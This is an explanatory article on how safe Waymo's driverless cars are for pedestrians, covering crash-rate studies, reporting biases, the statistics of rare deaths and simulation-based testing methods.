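*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kris Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, presents the company's method in a peer-reviewed journal and covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. The researchers found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, and none of the 11 crash types they examined was significantly more common than among human drivers. The latest figures are much more informative, because at their benchmark rate human drivers would have had only about 19 pedestrian injury crashes over those 56.7 million miles.

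An earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), also from Waymo, covered 7.1 million miles. It found that the driverless cars had fewer injury and police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. But when the researchers included every crash with any property damage, the comparison was inconclusive because they couldn't reliably estimate how many minor crashes human drivers have.

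Raw crash counts have the same problem. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Better driving may explain some of that fall, but NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in 2025, so the two figures don't cover the same types of incident.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers finance (Claims Journal, *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes*, 2020), has made a more independent comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' written accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, for example, but generally not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

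*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that 22 percent of 736 crashes were reportable or possibly reportable by that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. If the human rate is exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 59 to 75 percent. For crashes that injured anyone, the reduction was 81 percent, close to the 82 percent on Waymo's page. These figures combine pedestrians with everyone else, so they support Waymo's pedestrian estimate only indirectly.

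The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that during the study period Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. If the human figures include freeways, and freeways carry more than 22 percent of the traffic, the study understates how often people crash on ordinary streets, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

The two sets of results differ most for individual cities.

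| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's reduction in injury crashes | IIHS result for all police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% higher |

Austin's IIHS result comes from a small sample, but San Francisco's is harder to explain. Waymo's page shows a larger reduction there than in any other city, yet IIHS found only a modest one. Waymo's own injury rate varies little between the four cities, while its human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The 90 percent reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco therefore depends heavily on that benchmark being right.

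One possible explanation is that people in San Francisco report fewer minor crashes to the police. That would make the human crash rate look too low beside Waymo's crashes, which IIHS judged by the same standard everywhere. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that the result may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The result may also arise because Teoh and colleagues used regional mileage, which doesn't reflect how much of Waymo's driving is in the busiest districts. A researcher could test both ideas by recalculating the San Francisco figure for injury crashes alone, using the data Waymo publishes on where its cars drive.

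Waymo's crash figures include every collision regardless of fault, whereas a liability insurance claim means someone is seeking compensation from Waymo's side. The reinsurer Swiss Re led two studies of these claims in collaboration with Waymo. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the second study covered 25.3 million miles and found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, reductions of 88 and 92 percent. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in those claims could be anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so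 newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. The totals don't separate pedestrians from other people.

### Can the company's figures be trusted?

Waymo employees wrote much of this research, and even IIHS relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Sceptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash shows that this worry is reasonable.

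The written accounts that companies file sometimes omit injuries and airbag deployments. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from all operators, then compared the accounts with separate fields in the same reports. At least 7.5 percent of the accounts of crashes with a recorded injury didn't mention the injury, and at least 17.9 percent of those with a recorded airbag deployment didn't mention the deployment. These omissions affect studies that rely on the written accounts more than they affect Waymo's page, which takes injuries mainly from the separate field.

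In Waymo's favour, the law requires it to report these crashes, and it publishes the data so others can repeat its calculations. An injured pedestrian also has good reason to complain if the company doesn't report the crash. But a slight injury could go unrecorded, particularly if the person walked away.

Jang also offers a check that doesn't depend on mileage figures, so Waymo couldn't have skewed it by exaggerating how far its cars had driven. Every rear-end collision has one vehicle that strikes and one that gets hit, so across human drivers the two roles balance. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the driverless car hit another vehicle only about once for every eight times it was hit. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could explain part of this difference, because it would cause other drivers to hit them more often. The check covers collisions between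 vehicles, so it supports Waymo's general record more than its record with pedestrians.

### Is the comparison fair?

Critics point out that Waymo built its record in mild-weather cities that it had mapped in detail. The human benchmark comes from the same cities, with the same mild weather, so the comparison is reasonably fair for those places. But it's weak evidence about a snowy evening in Denver, where Waymo now carries passengers. The comparison could also favour Waymo slightly if the company takes cars off the road in bad storms, because the human figures include people who drove through them.

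The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure its cars' effect on the streets as they are now. This comparison is right for estimating how many injuries a fleet prevents if its rides replace average human driving. A ride that replaces a trip with a sober professional driver probably prevents fewer. No public data give a reliable crash rate for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across these outcomes. But if a careful driver had half the average rate of pedestrian injuries, Waymo's rate would still be about 85 percent lower than that driver's (third row of the first table). Whether driverless cars should be required to match or beat an attentive driver is a separate question.

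Crash rates per mile also don't account for how many pedestrians a car meets. A mile past a busy station puts a car near far more pedestrians than a mile through an industrial estate. Injuries per mile equal encounters with pedestrians per mile multiplied by the chance of an injury in each encounter. If Waymo's cars met half as many pedestrians per mile as the human drivers in the benchmark, a 93 percent reduction in injuries per mile would be a reduction of only about 85 percent per encounter.

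The true figure could also be better than 93 percent. Robotaxis stop at the kerb to pick people up and drop them off, which probably brings them close to more pedestrians than the average car. Weighting the benchmark by location accounts for some of this, but not for differences between routes or times of day. Waymo's sensors record the pedestrians its cars meet, so the company could publish the number of encounters. Researchers could then estimate the same number for human drivers by counting pedestrians and cars on a sample of the same streets at the same hours.

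Empty cars distort the overall injury figures much more than the pedestrian figures. In Jang's data, the car was empty in 52.1 percent of driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 14 percent of crashes with an empty car, 44 percent of those with an occupied driverless car, and 66 percent of those with a human driver. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in how often crashes cause injury.

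An empty robotaxi can injure a pedestrian as easily as a full one. Empty seats also can't explain why Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes in which their own airbags went off, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

### Harm without a collision

Crash records leave out danger that doesn't end in a collision. Streetsblog USA mentions Waymo cars that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. The car that drove past a loading school bus in Austin didn't add to the injury count because it didn't hit a child. If a pedestrian has to walk into traffic to get around a badly stopped robotaxi and another car hits her, she won't be counted among the seven either.

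Waymo notes that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle runs into a stopped Waymo. But crash records leave out other harm that driverless cars and human drivers do when they block bike lanes or pass stopped school buses, so nobody can tell from these records which group is worse. Cameras on school buses could provide a better comparison because they record violations by both, though a school district would also need to know how often each kind of vehicle encountered a stopped bus.

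Streetsblog USA also cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Those extra miles expose pedestrians to extra risk. But if Waymo's cars cause 93 percent fewer pedestrian injuries per mile, they would have to drive about 13 times as far as the cars they replace to injure as many pedestrians. This reasoning doesn't apply when the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus that was running anyway, because then every mile the robotaxi drives is an extra one.

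### What other companies publish

Nobody can make a similar estimate for most other companies. In the IIHS study, Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 and Zoox had 10, including some with a human supervisor in the car. According to IIHS, neither company volunteered its driverless mileage as Waymo does, so the researchers couldn't turn those counts into rates. The Los Angeles Times counted 18 crashes involving Zoox in California in 2026, but whether that is a high rate depends on how far the cars drove.

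The federal crash file can mislead researchers about which crashes involved driverless cars, because companies record the type of driver differently. Waymo enters "none", whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company, so a researcher who used that search to study driverless cars would be studying almost only Waymo.

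Tesla has mostly published crash rates for private cars using Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, rather than for its robotaxis. In the federal crash files from 2025, Tesla also withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. Without those accounts, outsiders can't do what IIHS did for Waymo, which was to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported a crash.

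Baidu regularly announces how many rides its driverless taxis have given in China, but ride counts don't measure safety. China has no public file of individual crashes comparable to the American one. To repeat Waymo's calculation in Wuhan, a researcher would need Baidu's pedestrian injury crashes, its driverless mileage there and the rate at which local drivers injure pedestrians.

Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used mileage that Waymo and Cruise had reported to California regulators and found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate in San Francisco. The comparison is rough because Waymo had driven only about a million miles without a driver and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. But both companies used cameras, lidar and radar, which suggests that similar sensors don't guarantee similar crash rates,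 even in the same city.

Waymo's record is poor evidence about a Tesla robotaxi, which has no lidar and runs different software. A camera-only car might do as well as Waymo's by day and much worse at night, and we can't tell from Waymo's seven crashes whether it does. The companies also choose different speeds, operating hours and rules for remote assistance, all of which affect pedestrians.

Even Waymo's crash record in one city doesn't automatically apply to another. In the insurance paper, Jang estimates each city's crash rate by combining its own record with the average for all cities. Across 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, each city's own record received a weight of only 12 to 46 percent, with the rest given to the average. Jang also treats each software release as a possible change in risk. An insurer pricing coverage for Waymo in Boston can start from the company's record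 in other cities and adjust for snow and unfamiliar streets. An outside insurer has no comparable starting point for a company that publishes no mileage.

William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems now crash less often than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry. IIHS wants a standardised national system for reporting crashes and mileage. If that system also recorded pedestrian injuries separately and broke the mileage down by city, time of day and software version, researchers could find out which companies' cars are safer around pedestrians.

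## How many miles would it take to show that few pedestrians die?

Seven pedestrian injury crashes are enough for a rough estimate of how often Waymo's cars hurt pedestrians. Deaths are much rarer, and no pedestrian is known to have died in a crash with one of its driverless cars over the same 271.3 million miles. The strength of that evidence depends on the distance driven, because a fleet that had driven only one mile could also have zero deaths.

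### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average, and the deaths are independent of each other. Over n miles it can expect r × n deaths, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that there are none:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

When rn equals 3, this chance is just under 5 percent. A fleet with a true rate above 3/n would therefore get through n miles without a death less than one time in 20. After n miles with no deaths, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (This bound puts the whole 5 percent on the high side, whereas the interval for the seven injury crashes put 2.5 percent on each side.)

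Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. The paper discloses that Kalra's spouse was then a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

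Even 275 million miles is enough only if the fleet is much safer than human drivers. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, with only a 5 percent chance of having none.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

If human drivers would cause 100 deaths over some distance, a fleet that is 20 percent safer would cause about 80. But chance alone moves a count of that size up or down by about 9 or 10, which could easily hide much of the difference. The distance has to be long enough for the difference to stand out from that variation, and an improvement half as large takes roughly four times the distance to detect.

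The RAND paper gives two distances for showing a 20 percent improvement in the overall death rate, and people often quote the smaller, 5 billion miles. After that distance, a fleet that really was 20 percent safer would have only a 50 percent chance of passing the test. It would need 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance, and a fleet that was 5 percent safer would need 215 billion for the same chance. These figures follow from the paper's formula, which is an approximation. An exact Poisson calculation raises the 11 billion to about 13 billion.

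*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The inaccuracy matters little when testing for a 20 percent improvement, which involves about 100 deaths, but it matters a lot for a large improvement. For a fleet 90 percent safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles. That must be too low, because the rule of three requires 275 million miles even if nobody dies.

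### The sum for pedestrians alone

Pedestrians make up less than a fifth of US road deaths, so a fleet must drive farther to show that it kills few pedestrians than to show that it kills few people overall. In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died over roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or about 0.21 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it matched this rate. If the projection of 6,529 deaths for 2025 is right, it would need 1.5 billion miles, because a lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate.

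The next table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to have about an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that it kills fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The distances are based on the 2024 rate and the exact calculation.

| True reduction in pedestrian deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 66 billion |
| 50% | 9 billion |
| 80% | 2.9 billion |
| 90% | 2.2 billion |
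| 93% | 1.4 billion |

The last row matches the reduction Waymo reports for pedestrian injuries. Waymo had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles by the end of March 2026 and added about 51 million in the next three months. At that pace it would reach 1.4 billion early in 2032, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

The national rate is the wrong comparison for a city taxi because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo's human benchmark of 93 pedestrian injury crashes is about 0.34 per million miles. The national figure, with the same correction for unreported crashes, is about 0.03. Per mile, human drivers therefore injure pedestrians about 11 times as often on the streets where Waymo operates as they do nationally.

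Deaths probably don't rise by as much, because traffic on the busiest streets is slow and a smaller share of the injured die. The number of miles needed depends heavily on how much deaths rise.

| Local rate of pedestrian deaths, compared with the national rate | Deaths expected from human drivers in 271.3 million miles | Death-free miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.6 | 1.4 billion |
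| 3 times | 1.7 | 470 million |
| 5 times | 2.9 | 280 million |
| 11 times | 6.4 | 130 million |

If human drivers kill pedestrians at more than about five times the national rate on these streets, Waymo's record already shows that its cars do at least as well. If the rate is three times the national one, Waymo has driven little more than half the miles needed to show this. A researcher could narrow the range by counting pedestrian deaths on surface streets in the five areas, using federal records of fatal crashes, and weighting the counts by where Waymo's cars drive.

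### Three fatal crashes

The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. Its 2026 article says the one in San Francisco happened "in January", which suggests January 2026, but Waymo's report to NHTSA dates it to January 2025. On the evening of 19 January, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light. One of them was an empty Waymo, which the report records at 0 mph. A passenger in another car died, along with a dog. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, called it the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

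The second crash happened in Tempe at 1:21 a.m. on 14 September 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, its car was slowing to turn right, with its signal on, and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The car was travelling at 8 mph. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) adds that a Chevrolet Camaro hit the 18-year-old motorcyclist seconds later and that its driver left the scene.

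Only the third person killed was a pedestrian. On the night of 7 August 2026, an SUV hit a man in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo, according to *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026). The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026).

On the available accounts, somebody else started all three fatal crashes that involved Waymo's cars, so the cars caused no deaths. The first two crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. Counting both gives a 95 percent upper bound of 6.3/n, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Counting only deaths that the cars caused gives an upper bound of 1.1, slightly below the 2024 national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo therefore seems to pass the comparison with the national rate only if we exclude crashes that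 others started.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The national rate includes every death, whoever was at fault, so it is too lenient a standard for a count of only the deaths that Waymo caused. It is too strict for a count of all the fatal crashes that involved Waymo's cars, because a crash with one death and three vehicles counts as one death nationally but involves three drivers. A fair comparison has to use the same counting rule for driverless cars and human drivers.

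Including Dallas would bring the count to one pedestrian death and raise the upper bound to 4.7/n. A fleet would then need 2.2 billion miles instead of 1.4 billion for the bound to match the national rate.

The main count should be of deaths in crashes that involved a robotaxi, rather than deaths a robotaxi caused, because involvement is harder to dispute. Judging cause depends on details that often come from the company, and a quick judgement can miss harm that the car added. In San francisco in 2023, a human driver hit the woman first, but the Cruise robotaxi then dragged her. However, counting involvement also includes crashes in which the robotaxi did nothing to the victim. ABC7's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports one in Los Angeles. According to Waymo, another car hit a woman who was pushing a cart across the street,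 then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. If she had died, her death would have been counted, although by this account the Waymo never touched her. It therefore makes sense to publish both counts, with a short description of each crash.

### When old miles lose their value

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays the same for all n miles, but companies keep changing their software. Kalra and Paddock warn that improvements made during a long test may require even more miles.

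Most of the software stays the same at each update, and companies test for new faults, so earlier miles should still count for something. A simple compromise is to give them less weight. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles between major updates, and each update halves the weight of all earlier miles. The record then counts as 50 million miles, plus 25 million, plus 12.5 million and so on, for a total that never exceeds 100 million. To reach the equivalent of 1.4 billion miles at that pace, old miles would have to keep more than 96 percent of their weight at each update. Nobody knows the right percentage, and it must depend on what the update changes. A new map colour in the passenger app shouldn't affect the record at all, but a new pedestrian detector might make much of it irrelevant.

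New cities cause a similar problem. In the data for Jang's insurance paper, more than 90 percent of 116 million driverless miles came from three metropolitan areas. Waymo's cars had driven 9 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026. Those miles alone would show only that the rate of pedestrian deaths there is below about 33 per 100 million miles, and that limit is about 155 times the national rate. Confidence that the cars will kill few pedestrians in Atlanta has to come mostly from other cities' data and from reasons to think that the cars will behave the same way in Atlanta.

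*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, accepts that it is normally wrong to assume the car doesn't change. It still defends the calculation, because a company's claim is too optimistic if its miles can't support it even when all of them are counted.

### The limit that Butler and Finelli found

Aircraft engineers had the same problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software that should fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand computers running at the same time.

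Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the software and then multiplying the versions' small chances of failure together. Multiplying works only if the versions fail independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Proving that the versions were independent enough would take as much testing as the method was supposed to save.

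At 25 miles an hour, the national rate of pedestrian deaths is about one in 19 million hours. Matching that rate is about 50 times less demanding than meeting the aircraft target, but a single test car would still need about 6,400 years to show that it had done so. A fleet of thousands can show it in a few years, but only by carrying passengers on public streets, which exposes pedestrians to the risk while the evidence accumulates. Butler and Finelli's limit therefore still applies to proof before release.

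### Adding miles to what is already known

The rule of three also leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. It gives the same result for a carefully engineered robotaxi and a student project if both have driven a million miles without a death. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* that mass deployment needs some basis for confidence before anyone has observed extensive safe driving.

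Bayesian statistics can combine that confidence with the miles driven. An assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible death rate is, and updates it as the fleet drives. But nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and with so few deaths, the details of the prior can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is no more than a tenth of the human one." It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied this method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

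With no deaths in n miles, the worst case is easy to find. Call the human rate p, the engineering goal ε, and the assessor's confidence that the car meets the goal θ. The least favourable prior assumes that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a car that doesn't is only just worse than human drivers, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

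θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

This table takes the national rate of pedestrian deaths as p and a tenth of it as ε.

| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Confidence in matching human drivers after 271.3 million death-free miles | Miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 1.5 billion |
| 70% | 80% | 1.1 billion |
| 90% | 94% | 390 million |

The miles add some confidence in every row, but less than the prior does. An assessor who starts at 90 percent confidence needs about a quarter as many miles as one who starts at 50 percent. Regulators should therefore examine the reasons for the initial confidence at least as closely as the mileage.

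A single death changes the result drastically. The method then also needs a lower limit on the car's death rate, since a car with a rate of zero could not have killed anyone. Suppose the assessor in the last row thinks that no car could have a rate below a hundredth of the human one. If one pedestrian had died in those 271.3 million miles, the guaranteed confidence would fall from 94 to 12 percent. This is the worst case, and a less pessimistic prior would give a higher figure. Still, the result can depend heavily on whether a death like the one in Dallas counts against the car.

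The initial confidence could come from a model like that of Popov and colleagues, in which an accident needs both a hazard on the road and a failure to respond to it. The car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it, and engineers can estimate much of this from ordinary driving data. But the model covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles and treats speeds below 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, as too slow for serious injury. On the curve that Hussain and colleagues estimated, a pedestrian hit at that speed has more than a one in three chance of dying, so a version for pedestrians would need a much lower threshold.

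Dividing the problem up this way still leaves a need for evidence. Suppose someone steps dangerously into a car's path once every 10,000 miles. The car would match the national death rate if about one in 47,000 of those encounters ended in a death. Showing this from road driving alone takes 140,000 encounters without a death, which is 1.4 billion miles again. Dividing the problem helps because engineers can stage encounters on a test track or in simulation without driving the miles between them.

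### Growing in stages

A company could also set out to show only that a death is unlikely during the next stage of its expansion. That is mainly what the public needs to know before the company expands, and fewer miles can support the claim. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini work out how much confidence a cautious start can justify. The fleet starts small, and each stage without an accident supports a somewhat larger one.

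In a simplified version, an assessor is 90 percent confident that a fleet's chance of killing anyone is practically zero, and knows nothing about the rate otherwise. Before the fleet has driven, the chance of a death in the first stage could be as high as 10 percent. If the fleet completes that stage without a death, the chance of one over the same distance again is at most 2.6 percent, whatever the unknown rate. This limit is low because a very dangerous fleet would probably have killed somebody already, while a slightly dangerous one will probably get through the next stage too. If the next stage is ten times as long as the first, the limit rises to 7.3 percent.

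This is a good argument for expanding gradually, and it gives regulators a reason to tie the size of each step to the miles already driven. But it relies on the next stage resembling the last, as it mostly does when a company doubles its mileage on the same streets with the same software. A company that doubles its mileage by adding freeways, snow or a new generation of vehicles doesn't meet that condition and should take smaller steps.

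Staged growth also doesn't protect the people who encounter the first cars. If the company was wrong to be confident in the cars at the start, it may find out when somebody is killed, but a small first stage limits how many people are exposed before the company finds out.

### Injuries and near-misses in place of deaths

Because deaths are rare, researchers often use more frequent events as stand-ins. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20 percent improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, compared with 11 billion for deaths. The idea dates back to at least 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury.

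For pedestrians the calculation is

deaths per mile = injuries per mile × share of injuries that are fatal

If the share of injured pedestrians who die were the same for Waymo as for human drivers, its cars would kill 93 percent fewer pedestrians, matching the reduction in injuries. The reduction in deaths would disappear only if a pedestrian hurt by a Waymo were about 13 times as likely to die as one hurt by a human driver on the same streets. This is stronger evidence than the absence of deaths, but it depends on an assumption about that share.

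The share of injury crashes that are serious isn't fixed. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall but 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or worse. Assuming a constant share would have predicted 3.6 times as many serious crashes as the cars had. The assumption overestimated the danger, and early braking probably explains part of the difference.

A fleet could also injure fewer pedestrians but kill more. Suppose one fleet hits 100 pedestrians at 10 mph, and another hits ten at 40 mph because it fails to detect them. On Hussain and colleagues' curve, about one person would die in the first group and six in the second. Injuries on city streets are a particularly poor guide to deaths on freeways, where a car may hit very few people but kill most of those it hits. Uber's test cars had hit no pedestrians in 18 months of recorded incidents before one killed Elaine Herzberg.

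Near-misses are more frequent still, but they are less closely related to deaths. Researchers usually define them by how close two road users came to colliding, in distance or in time, or by how hard the car braked. These measures work best for comparing similar cars on similar streets, such as cars running two versions of one company's software. They are less reliable for comparing a machine with a person, because the same gap can mean different risks. A car that reacts in half a second may pass a pedestrian safely at a distance that would be dangerous for a distracted driver.

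The car's own records also tend to leave out the near-misses that matter most. If the software never detects a pedestrian, it doesn't brake and has no distance to record, so the trip looks uneventful. A company that counted hard braking might see its figures improve after an update that made the detector worse. Roadside cameras would avoid this problem because they record a pedestrian whether or not the car detects her. Researchers could then check whether streets and software versions with more near-misses later have more injuries, before anyone relies on near-misses to predict deaths.

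## What can testing and simulation show before the public is exposed?

Dangerous encounters with pedestrians are rare on the road, but engineers can stage as many as they like on a test track or in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt if the car fails. A few dozen staged encounters can show that a car is dangerous. Showing that it is safe is harder, because testers also have to know how often each situation arises on real streets and whether the car would behave the same way there.

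### Staging a child between parked cars

Testers begin scenario-based testing by choosing situations from crash records, near-misses, lists of basic driving skills and their own imagination. Any set of situations should include a child stepping out between two parked cars.

The testers then turn the situation into numbers they can vary, such as how far ahead the child appears, how fast she moves and how fast the car is going. Each combination is one test case. They can grade the cases simply by how hard the car would have to brake if it reacted instantly. From 25 mph, stopping for a child 40 metres ahead takes a gentle deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared. At 12 metres it takes 5.2, which is an emergency stop, and at six metres it takes 10.4, which is more than the tyres can deliver.

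Testers then run the cases on a track or in a simulator. On a track, a child-sized dummy rides into the road on a robotic platform low enough for the car to drive over. This tests the real car, including its sensors and brakes, but every run takes time to set up. A simulator can complete thousands of runs overnight, but it runs the car's software in a modeled world.

To score a run, testers record whether the car hit the child and how fast it was going. If the car missed, they also measure how close it came, for instance by the time between the child leaving the car's path and the car reaching that point.

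Finally, they weight each result by how often the situation occurs. The figures in this example are invented.

| How far ahead the child appears | Times per million miles | Share of test runs with a collision | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25 m | 90 | 0% | 0 |
| 12 to 25 m | 9 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Less than 12 m | 1 | 40% | 0.40 |

The car would hit 0.58 children per million miles. If the testers had run equal numbers of cases from each row and counted the collisions, they would have found them in 14 percent of runs, but that figure does not measure how dangerous the car is on the road. The weighted result depends heavily on the second column, which is the hardest to fill in. If children appeared less than 12 metres ahead three times per million miles instead of once, the total would rise to 1.38.

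### Estimating a rare crash rate from a few runs

A simulator that faithfully copies real traffic rarely produces a crash. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) shows that the number of runs needed to estimate the crash probability to a given relative precision grows without limit as crashes get rarer. For an event that happens once in 1,000 runs, estimating the probability to within 1 percent of its true value takes about 10 million runs, according to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019).

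Importance sampling gets round this by making dangerous events common in the simulator and then correcting for having done so. Each run receives a weight:

weight = chance of this run in real traffic / chance of this run in the test

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose each run simulates one mile, and the testers want to estimate the collision rate in the bottom row of the table. In real traffic, a child appears less than 12 metres ahead in one mile out of a million. The testers make this happen in half of their runs, so each of those runs has a weight of one in a million divided by one half, or 0.000002. In 500 runs, the child appears that close 250 times, and the car hits her in 100 of those. The estimate is 100 × 0.000002 / 500, or 0.4 collisions per million miles, as in the table. Its standard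 error is about 9 percent. To get the same precision without importance sampling, the testers would have to simulate about 300 million miles.

The method works well only if testers know roughly which events lead to crashes. In this example, an ordinary run without a late child has a weight of about 2, so a single unexpected crash in one of those runs would raise the estimate about 10,000-fold. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out that an ideal choice of test runs would remove the sampling error but requires knowing the crash probability in advance.

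### When the simulated children behave wrongly

The weights come from a model of how people behave, so the estimate is wrong if the model is wrong. Suppose children on real streets appear late five times per million miles instead of once. The true rate is then 2 collisions per million miles, but the simulator still gives 0.4, with the same small standard error. More runs would shrink that standard error without correcting the estimate. If real children also run where the simulated ones walk, and the car therefore hits 80 percent of them instead of 40, the true rate is 4, ten times the estimate.

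Weighting also can't correct for behaviour the model never produces. If no simulated child turns back for a dropped ball, the testers will learn nothing about how the car handles one who does.

Human behaviour is hard to model well even on highways, where drivers have fewer options than pedestrians do. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated two standard models of human driving and found the resulting speeds and gaps between vehicles clearly unnatural. They couldn't measure the error because they couldn't compare these results with the Virginia and Shanghai recordings that other researchers had used to tune the models. They argue that the models fall short because engineers designed them to study traffic flow, which depends on typical behaviour, whereas crashes depend on unusual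 behaviour.

### Teaching traffic to be difficult

A busy street has far more variables than one child and one car, and the efficiency of importance sampling falls exponentially as variables are added. Feng and colleagues therefore let the simulated vehicles behave naturally, except for a few whose behaviour they changed at critical moments. This is reasonable because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5 percent of fatal injuries in American traffic crashes.

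Testers still have to decide which vehicle should drive dangerously, when and how. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because so little of what happens in normal traffic is relevant to crashes. The "dense" version discards the moments when no crash is near and joins up the rest. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment the method keeps.

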